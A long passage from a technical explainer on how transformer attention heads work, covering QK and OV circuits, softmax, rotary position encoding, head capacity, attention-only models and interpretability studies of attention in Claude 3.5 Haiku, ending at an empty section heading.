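A resting place also lets the head test combinations of features at the query position. The difference between two scores is linear in the query vector, so a head with one target and one resting place can be set up to attend to the target only when two query features are both present, but not to attend to it only when exactly one is present. A second resting place makes this possible. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when their features are present and 0 otherwise, the target can have a score of 0 and the resting places scores of $0.5 - a - b$ and $a + b - 1.5$. The first resting place then scores highest when neither feature is present, the second when both are, and the target when exactly one is.

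The length of the text also matters, because many low weights can add up. *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a new attention design, shows that the best of $n$ positions receives at least $1 - \delta$ of the attention if its score leads all others by $\ln((n-1)/\delta)$. To guarantee 99% of the attention, the lead must be 11.5 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 16.1 in one of 100,000. A position that leads all others by exactly 10 receives 96% of the attention in the shorter text but only 18% in the longer one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of positions grows. In the paper's experiment, a head trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly as the sets grew beyond that size.

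The model processes a key position without access to the later tokens that might attend to it. According to the notes, an MLP layer at that position can still make a very large number of ANDs readable at once, as universal AND does, and a later query can then choose the read-off vector for the relevant one. But a single head's key vector has only 128 numbers, so it can't carry all of those ANDs with equal accuracy.

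### What softmax cancels

Adding the same number to every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which the softmax then divides out. Any part of the score that is the same for all key positions therefore has no effect. Biases show what this removes. If the query is $W_Qx_i + b_Q$ and the key is $W_Kx_j + b_K$, their dot product has four terms:

$$x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q^{\top}W_K x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}b_K \;+\; b_Q^{\top}b_K.$$

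The last two terms don't depend on $j$, so they cancel in the softmax, and the key bias $b_K$ has no effect on the attention pattern. The query bias $b_Q$ remains in the second term, where it changes the scores of keys with certain features by the same amount whatever the query is.

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, tested this on an already trained sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa-large. Replacing all its key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 left its accuracy unchanged at 96.4%, while doing the same to its query biases reduced it to 70.1%.

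A feature with the same value at every key position can't influence where the head attends, however strongly the key matrix reads it, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount. A query feature on its own would also change all the scores equally, so it affects attention only through the key features it is paired with.

### How rotary encoding adds distance

So far the score has depended only on what the two positions hold, not on where they are. If a text repeated a single token and the model had no other information about position, every position would hold the same vector, and no head could prefer the previous token to any other. Many current models supply this information inside the QK circuit by a method called rotary position encoding. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position.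 Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} R^{\,j-i}\, W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $R$ is the rotation for a distance of one token. The head therefore applies a different bilinear form at each distance. In the usual version, the fastest pair of coordinates turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If a feature at the query position and one at the key position line up perfectly in one of these pairs at distance zero, their contribution to the score changes with distance as follows.

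| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 | −0.95 |
| Slowest pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The fast pairs can't help a head find a feature at an unknown distance, but they are good for picking out a particular distance. A head can attend to the previous token by rotating its queries one step relative to its keys, so that they line up only at a distance of 1. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B uses the pairs in this way. Its queries and keys are largest in the slow pairs, and the heads that rely on the fast pairs attend by position, such as two in the first layer that attend to the current token and the previous one. Urrutia (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, reports the same correspondence across the heads of several language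 models. On tasks that required either position or content, performance depended on whether the heads had access to the appropriate speeds.

Over 128,000 tokens, even the slowest pair of dimensions makes about two full turns, so a feature that should increase attention decreases it at some distances. Barbero and colleagues interpret the fifty-fold slower rotation in Llama 3 as a response to this problem. They also trained models with 2 billion parameters in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate at all. These models predicted text slightly better than models in which every pair rotated.

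Rotation also stops softmax from cancelling the key bias, which now contributes $q_i^{\top}R^{\,j-i}b_K$. This term varies with distance, so it can make the head favor certain distances. The equation that rules out XOR still holds among key positions at the same distance.

### How many feature pairs one head can check

The 2024 notes ask how many skip feature-bigrams a single head can look for. Given a list of pairs $B$, the score should count how many of them are present at the two positions. The obvious construction adds up one rank-1 matrix for each pair:

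$$M = \sum_{(a,b) \in B} r_a r_b^{\top}.$$

If the features are at right angles, there is no interference. But the rank of $M$ can't exceed $d_h$, so in general the head can check only about $d_h$ pairs, or 128 for the sizes used earlier. It can check more if the pairs form blocks. For example, to pair each of ten titles with each of a thousand names, the query matrix can add up the readings of all the titles, and the key matrix can add up the readings of all the names. The block of 10,000 pairs then has only rank 1.

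If the features are in superposition and the head can tolerate some error, it can check many more arbitrary pairs. The notes add up the rank-1 matrices for a much longer list, then project the sum onto $d_h$ random dimensions and scale it up to restore the signal. A pair that is present still adds about 1 to the score. If one feature is present at each position and neither belongs to a pair on the list, each pair on the list adds interference of about

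$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

with a random sign. The first factor is the typical overlap of two random directions in the stream, and the second is their typical overlap after the projection. For $|B|$ pairs, the total comes to about $\sqrt{|B|/(d\,d_h)}$, which stays below 1 until the list has about $d_h \times d$ pairs. With $d_h = 128$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is roughly 524,000 pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

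This number shows how the capacity grows, not what a real head achieves. If 20 features are present at each position instead of one, 400 combinations interfere, and the total interference is 20 times larger. Keeping it below 1 then limits the list to about 1,300 pairs. A feature that appears in more than about 128 pairs also causes too much interference on its own, because the error from each pair can reach about $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$ when the feature is present without its partner.

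For arbitrary pairs, no cleverer construction could do much better. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, studies a layer that must recognise $m'$ relations among $m$ items, with one item at each position. As with lists of ANDs, the weights must contain enough bits to specify which relations to recognise, here about $m'\log(m^2/m')$. The total key dimension of the layer, meaning the number of heads times $d_h$, must therefore be at least about

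$$\frac{m'}{d}\,\log\frac{m^2}{m'}.$$

This matches the notes' count up to logarithmic factors, although the notes allow several features at a position and Adler doesn't.

Adler also gives a reason to use many small heads. Suppose each item has only one other item to attend to, so attending to several places at once brings no benefit. Splitting a fixed total key dimension among more heads can still help, because each score then picks up interference only from the relations stored in its own head. In experiments with single layers, the best number of heads grew in proportion to $m/d$. Multiple heads kept their advantage in a complete transformer layer trained on GPT-2's token embeddings.

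### When one rule covers every pair

The limit on arbitrary pairs doesn't apply when a single linear map connects the features of each pair. If a matrix $T$ turns each query feature's vector into its partner's, a scaled-up version of $T$ with rank $d_h$ checks all the pairs at once, and the number of pairs can grow exponentially with $d_h$. In the notes' example, if one rotation turned each famous woman's feature vector into her husband's, a head could attend from any of the women to a mention of her husband without storing the couples individually. According to the notes, this particular relation probably doesn't hold in real models.

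If $T$ leaves every vector unchanged, each feature is its own partner, and the head is a copy-checking head, which attends to positions that share features with the query. According to the notes, the model might first learn individual pairs, such as "feature 16 at the query, feature 16 at the key", each of which adds a matrix $r_k r_k^{\top}$. After 128 such pairs with perpendicular vectors, the sum leaves every vector in a 128-dimensional subspace unchanged. The head then also matches features in that subspace that it never learned individually, so memorising enough pairs has produced the general rule. The notes describe this rule as a simpler description of the head than a list of pairs.

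A rule of this kind appears in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how the model breaks lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires comparing the number of characters so far in the current line with the width of earlier lines. The character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that needs only about six dimensions, and the line widths lie along another. In the residual stream, the directions for equal counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The query and key matrices of certain heads align each count with a slightly larger width, bringing their cosine similarity close to 1. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

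Storing each quantity as a single number would not have worked, because the score would be the product of the count and the width, which keeps growing with the count instead of peaking where the two match. Because so many counts share six dimensions, the curve also causes some interference between counts that are far apart. This raises some of the wrong scores, but the matching score still gets the largest softmax weight.

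### How precise do the scores have to be?

A commenter on the notes objected that they understated the role of softmax. The commenter argued that models rarely need to count matching features exactly, and that softmax probably acts more like a function that picks out the highest score, which allows solutions with far fewer dimensions. For example, a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token needs only two dimensions. It can place the vocabulary's tokens at equal intervals around a circle and use the same point for a token's query and its key, so that the dot product is highest when the two tokens are the same. A third dimension can give a default position a score just below that of a perfect match, so the head attends there when no token matches.

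As the commenter noted, the example ignores the limits of numerical precision. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, a perfect match scores only $8 \times 10^{-9}$ higher than the nearest wrong token. Widening that gap to 10 would require multiplying the scores by more than a billion.

Jake Mendel, who co-wrote the notes, replied that they didn't disagree about softmax. The notes' construction also works best when softmax selects sharply, and features are usually so sparse that a pair of positions contains at most one skip feature-bigram. If only the highest score matters, errors can be somewhat larger, but this changes only the logarithmic factor in the number of pairs. Mendel thinks the two-dimensional solution works because each position holds exactly one token. It fails when features can occur together. Suppose three features have unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, and the query matches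 the one at 45. A position with only that feature scores 1, but a position with the other two scores $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$, even though the 45-degree feature is absent.

The reply seems right for features in general, but trained models also compare many properties that take only one value at a time, such as a line's width or an item's place in a list. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues measured how many dimensions such comparisons use in the open models Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They averaged the products of each query coordinate with each key coordinate over pairs of positions that matched in some property, then subtracted the average over pairs that didn't. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of dimensions the comparison uses.

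Lee, Belinkov and colleagues tested heads on prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held a given object. Heads that found the right box compared the order of the objects in only two or three dimensions and their identity in nine or ten. When the researchers swapped these parts of the keys between two boxes, most of the attention moved to the wrong box. Swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect. In another test, heads that picked out the fruits or animals in a list used one dimension for each of five categories. Swapping these dimensions moved only part of the attention, so these heads must also compare something else.

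When several skip feature-bigrams are present, a sharp softmax attends only to the position with the most matches and ignores one that has a single important match. The notes also leave open whether this behavior is useful or a flaw, and nobody has settled the question.

### Tracing the scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic began to expand the attention scores of a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into pairs of features (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. These express the stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors, a bias and an error, which is the part that the features miss. Substituting the sums for the query and key positions into the score gives one term for each combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. These terms, called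 QK attributions, add up exactly to the score, and listing them by size shows which pairs of features attracted the head's attention. To choose which heads to examine, the researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to the influence of one feature on another in the next layer.

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model copies "Sally" from its first mention, but not why it attends there. The attributions show that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side, within the QK circuits of these heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's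 heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect, which suggests that later heads can compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally".

In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, two comparisons make the head attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Pairs that mix a feature from one comparison with a feature from the other contribute little. A rank-1 matrix would also give weight to the mixed pairs, so the head uses at least two dimensions to attend from "Mary" to "Sue".

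A French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), and the model answers "grand". The heads that turn "small" into "large" respond to features for "opposite" on the query side and "adjective" on the key side, among others. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model answer with "petit" or words of similar meaning. Suppressing "adjective" had a similar but weaker effect.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attend to the tokens of option B, 1945, because those tokens carry a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score comes from the query bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. A query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens this tendency. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to option A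 or C, which changed the model's choice. They couldn't trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because autoencoder errors obscured the earlier steps.

In another prompt, the model has to judge whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when the two don't match, as with "red". The same pair of features, such as "yellow" and "banana", raises the attention score in the first kind of head and lowers it in the second. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from yes to no. Here the QK circuits test a relation between two positions directly, without an MLP layer first combining the two features. The model doesn't seem to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with "yellow". The same heads also helped to check sums such as $18 + 5 = 23$.

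### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

QK attributions explain a single attention score, but a head's attention depends on how that score compares with the scores for other tokens. To know why a head attended to one token, we may need to know what kept it from attending to another. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they had to search by hand for the ones that mattered. Their examples also leave out the effect of position, which would matter if a text mentioned two aunts. Rotary encoding adds information about distance that isn't in the residual stream, so the method has to be adapted for models that use it.

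A few prompts can also mislead about what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examined heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a wide range of texts and found that the head that selects multiple-choice answers seldom deals with multiple-choice questions. It more often helps the model repeat earlier content, by attending to whatever the model has marked as relevant. The features that mark relevance in different kinds of text are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The head can therefore treat them as the same feature, although a component with other weights could tell them apart.

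Another head attends to places that don't belong with the others. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all are in a certain country, when one is not. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any other city in 98% of the sentences. The vectors for countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 when the head's query for the country is compared with its keys for the cities. For cities elsewhere, the query-key similarity is about zero. The head therefore picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the cities that match the country. On ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognise. In one case the head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had written features for Zambia there.

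A good explanation of individual examples may not predict what a head does on others. One head in the same study attends from the second part of a year to the first when the tokenizer splits the year in two, as in "1" and "776". As expected, the attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. They don't show that the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, which Luger and colleagues discovered by trying every year. Luger and colleagues also don't know how often heads follow rules such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B". A head can implement such a rule by giving A a higher score than B, but researchers can see the rule only by studying the competing positions together.

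## What the OV circuit can carry, and what a whole head can do

With the attention weights fixed, the OV circuit multiplies the vector at every attended position by the same matrix and takes a weighted average of the results. It can therefore move features between positions and change their directions, but it generally can't remove the interference between them. The whole head can do more because its attention weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream.

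### A weighted average

If the stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f_k(j)\Big)\, W_O W_V\, u_k.$$

For each feature, the head averages the feature's value over the attended positions and writes the result along the vector $W_O W_V u_k$.

If this vector points the same way as $u_k$, the head copies the feature. To find copying heads, Elhage and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps the attended token to the model's output scores. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own scores.

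A head can also relabel a feature by writing it along a new vector. If a head copied "this token is Golden" to the position of "Gate" without changing its vector, the same vector would represent both "this token is Golden" and "the previous token was Golden". The head avoids this if $W_O W_V = u' r^{\top}$, where $r$ reads "this token is Golden" and $u'$ is the vector for "the previous token was Golden". Rotating a whole subspace relabels many features at once, such as one for each token in the vocabulary.

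If a head in a later layer moves information that an earlier head wrote, their two OV matrices multiply into a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

Averaging also limits what a head can output. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the average always lies in the region between the value vectors, because the attention weights are positive and add up to 1. A head that attends equally to every position therefore outputs the proportion of tokens that are digits rather than the number of digits, giving 0.3 both when 3 of 10 tokens are digits and when 30 of 100 are. Models can still build up counts from many positions. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up token lengths to get the character counts it uses to break lines.

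Averaging also discards information about which features occurred together. A red square at one position and a blue circle at another give the same average as a red circle and a blue square. To preserve the combinations, an MLP layer has to write a feature such as "red square" at the source position before the head reads from that position.

However, averaging can reduce interference in a feature that many positions share. If "this text is French" is present at 100 positions, and the interference varies independently between them, averaging makes the interference about ten times smaller. A feature present at only one of those positions becomes 100 times smaller in the same average, so it is harder to read.

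### What passes through with the feature

Suppose a head attends to a single position $j$. Any reading of what the head writes is then also a linear reading of the source:

$$r \cdot (W_O W_V\, x_j) = \big((W_O W_V)^{\top} r\big) \cdot x_j.$$

So no linear reader of the head's output can be more accurate than the best linear reader at the source. If the best linear reading of an AND is off by 1/4 at the source, it is off by at least 1/4 after the move, and the head's low rank can increase the error. The OV circuit can separate overlapping features, such as "cat" and "happy", with suitable read-off vectors, but it can't remove interference that remains in the best linear reading.

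For example, suppose a head moves the feature "Golden Gate" from the position of "Gate" to that of "Bridge". It gives 0.9 of its attention to "Gate" and 0.1 to the marker at the start of the text, where the feature's reading is 0. Other features at "Gate" shift the reading by up to 0.3. The head writes the value $h$ at "Bridge", where the MLP layer reads it with either one neuron or the two-neuron rounding step from the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

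| "Golden Gate" | Interference | Reading at "Gate" | Head writes $h$ | One neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{5}{3}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$ | Two neurons, rounding $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1 |
| present | +0.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 1 |
| present | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 | 1 |
| absent | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The head shrinks the feature and the interference by the same factor, so the false reading is still 30% of a true one. A single neuron removes the false reading, but it increases the error from 0.2 to 0.3 when the feature is present. Two neurons remove both errors.

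Filtering works less well after the head has averaged several positions. If the head attends equally to three positions, one true reading of 1 and two readings of 0 average to 0.33, nearly the same as the 0.30 average of three false readings of 0.3. An MLP layer at the source positions could have removed the false readings before the head averaged them.

Some newer designs put a nonlinear step inside the head. *GatedV* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) applies SiLU to the value vectors before the head averages them. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 2.0% in a small language model with 2.3 million parameters and by 2.4% in one with 26 million. Applying SiLU only to the queries made the smaller model worse.

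In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at several places in the attention layer of larger models. A gate multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the stream. The table gives the perplexity of their 15-billion-parameter models.

| Change to the attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.03 |
| Gate on the keys | 6.02 |
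| Gate on the queries | 5.98 |
| Gate on the values, before averaging | 5.82 |
| Gate after averaging, before the output matrix | 5.76 |
| Gate after the output matrix | 6.02 |
| 16 more query heads, no gate | 5.95 |

The two gates between the value and output matrices, which stop the OV circuit from being a single linear map, helped most. The extra heads added as many parameters as the best gate but helped much less. These results suggest that the linearity of the OV circuit limits ordinary models. Qiu and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement to the gates switching off much of a head's output.

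### How a head can act as a neuron

Without any gate, a head can still apply a threshold through its attention weights. Suppose it divides its attention between a target position with score $s$ and a fixed resting position with score $s_0$. The target's weight is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + e^{s_0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_0)}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(s - s_0).$$

For a given query, $s$ is a linear function of the target's vector and $s_0$ is a constant. The weight is therefore a sigmoid of a linear function, like the activation of a neuron that uses sigmoid instead of ReLU.

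For example, suppose the head that ranked positions by $b_1 + b_2$ gives its resting position a score of 1.5, and all scores are multiplied by 10. The target's score minus the resting position's is then $10(b_1 + b_2) - 15$, so the target's weight is 0.993 when both features are present, 0.007 when one is, and almost exactly 0 when neither is. If the OV circuit reads 1 at the target and 0 at the resting position, the head writes the AND of the two features with an error below 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the best linear reading. The OV circuit must read different values at the two positions, because a weighted average of two equal values doesn't depend on the weights.

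Resting positions seem to be common in trained models, beyond cases like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of the attention in models without gates, but only 4.8% in models with a gate before the output matrix. This is likely because the gate can reduce a head's output directly, so unused attention no longer has to go to a position where it has little effect.

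The head's output is also like a gated neuron's, since it multiplies a sigmoid of one linear reading by other linear readings. But all the features that a head moves from one position share the same attention weight, so a head with 128-dimensional values can't apply a different threshold to each feature, whereas every neuron in an MLP layer has its own. The head also divides its attention among other positions, so it behaves like a neuron only if their scores are low enough.

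### Building an MLP layer from heads

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, use this sigmoid to replace each neuron with one head that has one-dimensional queries, keys and values. They add an extra position to the text, with the value 1 in a dimension where all other positions have 0. Each token may attend only to itself and to this extra position.

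Let $z$ be the neuron's linear reading of the stream. The head uses $z$ as its query. The key is 0 at the token itself and −1 at the extra position, which gives scores of 0 and $-z$. The softmax turns these into weights of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$ for the token and $\mathrm{sigmoid}(-z)$ for the extra position. The value is $z$ at the token and 0 at the extra position, so the weighted average is

$$z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \mathrm{SiLU}(z).$$

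If $z = 2$, the token attends to itself with a weight of 0.88 and the average is 1.76. If $z = -2$, the weight is 0.12 and the average is −0.24. The output matrix then multiplies the neuron's output column by this average, as an MLP layer would.

This is a weighted average of 0 and $z$, so it always lies between them. The nonlinearity determines where it falls.

The construction is exact for SiLU. For ReLU, the head can use $\mathrm{SiLU}(cz)/c$, which differs from $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ by at most $0.28/c$. The construction doesn't directly cover gated neurons, because they also multiply by a second reading.

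Huben and Morris show that replacing every MLP layer in this way turns a standard transformer into one that has only attention heads. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and the conversion would add 49,152 more, one for each MLP neuron. The new model would also probably run more slowly, because it would replace large matrix multiplications with many small ones and compute attention scores that it then discards.

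The restriction on where tokens may attend is also a difficulty, because a normal model lets each token attend to all earlier ones. Huben and Morris can build the restriction into the query and key matrices, but this requires an extra residual stream dimension for every position in the text. In their calculation for GPT-2, the permitted attention scores must also be raised by more than a billion. They expect such large weights to cause problems in training.

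*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the more general result that two layers of attention heads, with no MLP layer, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded set of inputs. Like the construction of Huben and Morris, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### What small attention-only models learn

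One test of trained models is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced the task to three names between two markers. After "John Mary John", for example, the answer is "Mary". The models had no MLP layers or normalisation.

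A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the prompt, but gave each a probability of about 0.5. Splitting the same number of parameters between two heads raised accuracy to 100%. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names, and the other wrote roughly the correct name minus the repeated one, so the repeated name nearly cancelled when the two outputs were added.

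However, this version of the task doesn't require a head to act as a neuron. One head could attend equally to the first two names and copy them, while the other attended to the third name and wrote its negative. The correct name would then score 0.5, the repeated name −0.5 and every other name 0. The attention weights in this solution depend only on position, so the computation is linear in the tokens. A single head can't add the first two names while subtracting the third, because it applies one matrix to all three with positive weights.

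The task is harder without information about position. The model must score a name that occurs once higher than names that occur twice or not at all, and no fixed weighted sum of the counts does this for every pair of names. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position embeddings, its accuracy was about 70%. The task is small, with six names and 60 possible sequences, and the training data included all of them.

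Ndubuaku and colleagues compared attention-only and standard transformers on language modelling. They measured loss in nats. A gap of 0.47 nats means the better model typically gives the correct token 1.6 times as much probability.

| What the two models have in common | Standard model's lead, in nats |
|---|---|
| Number of layers | 0.47 |
| Computation used in training | 0.26 |
| Number of parameters | 0.006 |

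In the last comparison, the attention-only model had 20 layers and the standard one had four, and each had 24 million parameters. The lead of 0.006 comes from two pairs of training runs. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable late in training and finished behind the attention-only model.

The remaining gap was largest where the context contained little useful information. The attention-only model was worse at predicting the question at the start of each training document, where it had to rely more on what it had learned in training. But it was more accurate, by 74% to 66%, on science questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained these models on synthetic reasoning text. They predicted a larger gap, of 0.02 to 0.05 nats, for models trained on educational web text, and measured 0.04.

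An attention-only model is also limited in what it can compute when its input is a single token. There is no other position to attend to, so every attention weight is 1. Ndubuaku and colleagues prove that the whole network is then a linear map of the embedding, apart from one scaling factor per layer that comes from normalisation. An MLP layer can compute nonlinear functions even of a single token.

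These results show that additional attention layers can replace most of what MLP layers contribute in small models (at most 87 million parameters). The study measured performance and the spectra of the weights, not what individual heads compute, so it doesn't show that any trained head imitates a neuron. At equal size, the attention-only models needed about twice as much computation per token.

### One template for both

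*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes attention heads and MLP layers with a single formula, $\phi(S)\,U$. The scores $S$ measure how well the stream matches a set of keys, the function $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $U$ contains the values that the weights multiply.

In an MLP layer, the keys are the rows of the input matrix and the values are the columns of the output matrix. Both are fixed after training, so the scores are linear in the stream. In an attention head, the keys and values come from the stream at the attended positions, so the scores are bilinear. If the vector at a key position never changes, as at the extra position in Huben and Morris's construction, the score for that position becomes linear.

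Chen and colleagues use the shared formula to trace predictions back to the input. Because the stream is a sum, they can divide each score among the components that wrote to the stream, then repeat this layer by layer back to the tokens. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with 100 "John and Mary" sentences. The best version gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of the sentences when they traced contributions through queries, keys and values, but no version exceeded 21% when they traced only the keys.

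The method must still treat attention heads and MLP layers differently. Softmax responds only to differences between scores, so for attention the method measures how much a component's contribution varies between positions. For MLP layers it measures the size of the contribution, because a neuron responds to the score itself. A head's attention weights must also add up to 1, whereas all the neurons in an MLP layer can be inactive at once.

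The results also fit the idea of a resting position. In the heads that copy the correct name, the value from that name had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the head's output, compared with 0.08 for the value from the marker at the beginning of the text. Attending to the marker therefore adds little in the direction that these heads write. But Chen and colleagues tested the tracing on only one task, whose mechanism researchers already knew.

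The formula describes how both heads and MLP layers select and write, but they can't necessarily read the same features. The table below compares the readers in the standard design, where $d_h$ is the length of a head's queries, keys and values.

| Reader | What it sees | What it does | Form a feature must take | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | One position, usually in every dimension | Applies a separate nonlinear function to each of thousands of weighted sums | A dot product reads it with an error small enough for later computation | Features at other positions that no head has moved, and features that only a nonlinear decoder can recover |
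| QK circuit | Two positions, through at most $d_h$ dimensions of each | Multiplies readings from the two positions to give a score, which softmax compares with other scores | A dot product ranks the right position first by a clear margin | The XOR of two features at a key position, unless an earlier component has written a feature that makes it linearly readable |
| OV circuit | All attended positions, through at most $d_h$ dimensions | Applies one matrix and averages the results | A dot product reads it accurately enough for the next reader, since interference passes through | Features in its null space, and ANDs that no earlier component has computed |
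| Whole head | The query position and all positions it may attend to | Multiplies linear readings by attention weights that depend nonlinearly on the stream | One reading sets the attention and another supplies the content | A separate threshold for each feature it moves from a position |

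## What has already been written when a component reads

A component can use a feature only if the model has already written it somewhere the component can read. Whether the component can use it depends on the order of the layers, the positions of the tokens and the form of the feature.

### Sequential and parallel blocks

A head in layer 5 reads the stream as layer 4 left it, so it can't use anything that layer 6 writes. The heads of one layer run at the same time and can't read each other's outputs either. In the usual design, the MLP layer then runs after the heads. If $A(x)$ is what the heads add to the stream $x$, and $\Phi$ is the MLP layer, one block of the model computes

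$$x + A(x) + \Phi\big(x + A(x)\big).$$

Some models, including the Pythia family of open models, run the heads and the MLP layer side by side instead:

$$x + A(x) + \Phi(x).$$

Suppose the heads of a block bring "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and the MLP layer has a neuron that combines the two. In a sequential block, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + 1 - 1) = 1$. In a parallel block, "Golden Gate" hasn't arrived when the neuron reads the stream, so the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, and the next block has to combine them.

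To find out how much this matters in trained models, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, measured how much each MLP layer's output changed when its input left out what the same block's heads had added. They then took GPT-2-large, which has 36 blocks, and switched some of them to the parallel form without retraining. Switching 18 of the least sensitive blocks raised the loss by only 0.02, but switching four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29.

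Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, cut this connection in every block of a trained GPT-2. Its predictions became much worse, though less so than when they removed the heads altogether. They then trained models in which each later MLP layer reads the first attention layer's output instead of its own block's. These models predicted text slightly better than standard ones. An MLP layer can therefore work without its own block's attention output if the model is trained that way from the start, although it still reads what the heads in earlier blocks have added to the stream.

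### What the causal mask fixes

The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. It sets the scores of later positions to $-\infty$, so softmax gives them a weight of exactly zero (*Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors*, 2025).

The stream at position 40 depends only on the first 40 tokens, and so do the keys and values that heads compute from it. Later tokens can't change them, so a model can store the keys and values while it generates text. A query at position 100 can depend on all of the first 100 tokens.

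Layer order also applies between positions. A head in layer 5 at position 100 reads the residual stream at position 40 as it was after layer 4, even if the model finished processing position 40 long before. Suppose layer 20 is the first to detect, at position 40, that a remark is sarcastic. Heads at position 100 can read this only in layer 21 or later. Earlier layers can receive the information only if the model expresses it in the text it generates, because each generated token enters the model at the first layer.

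### How one head writes another head's keys

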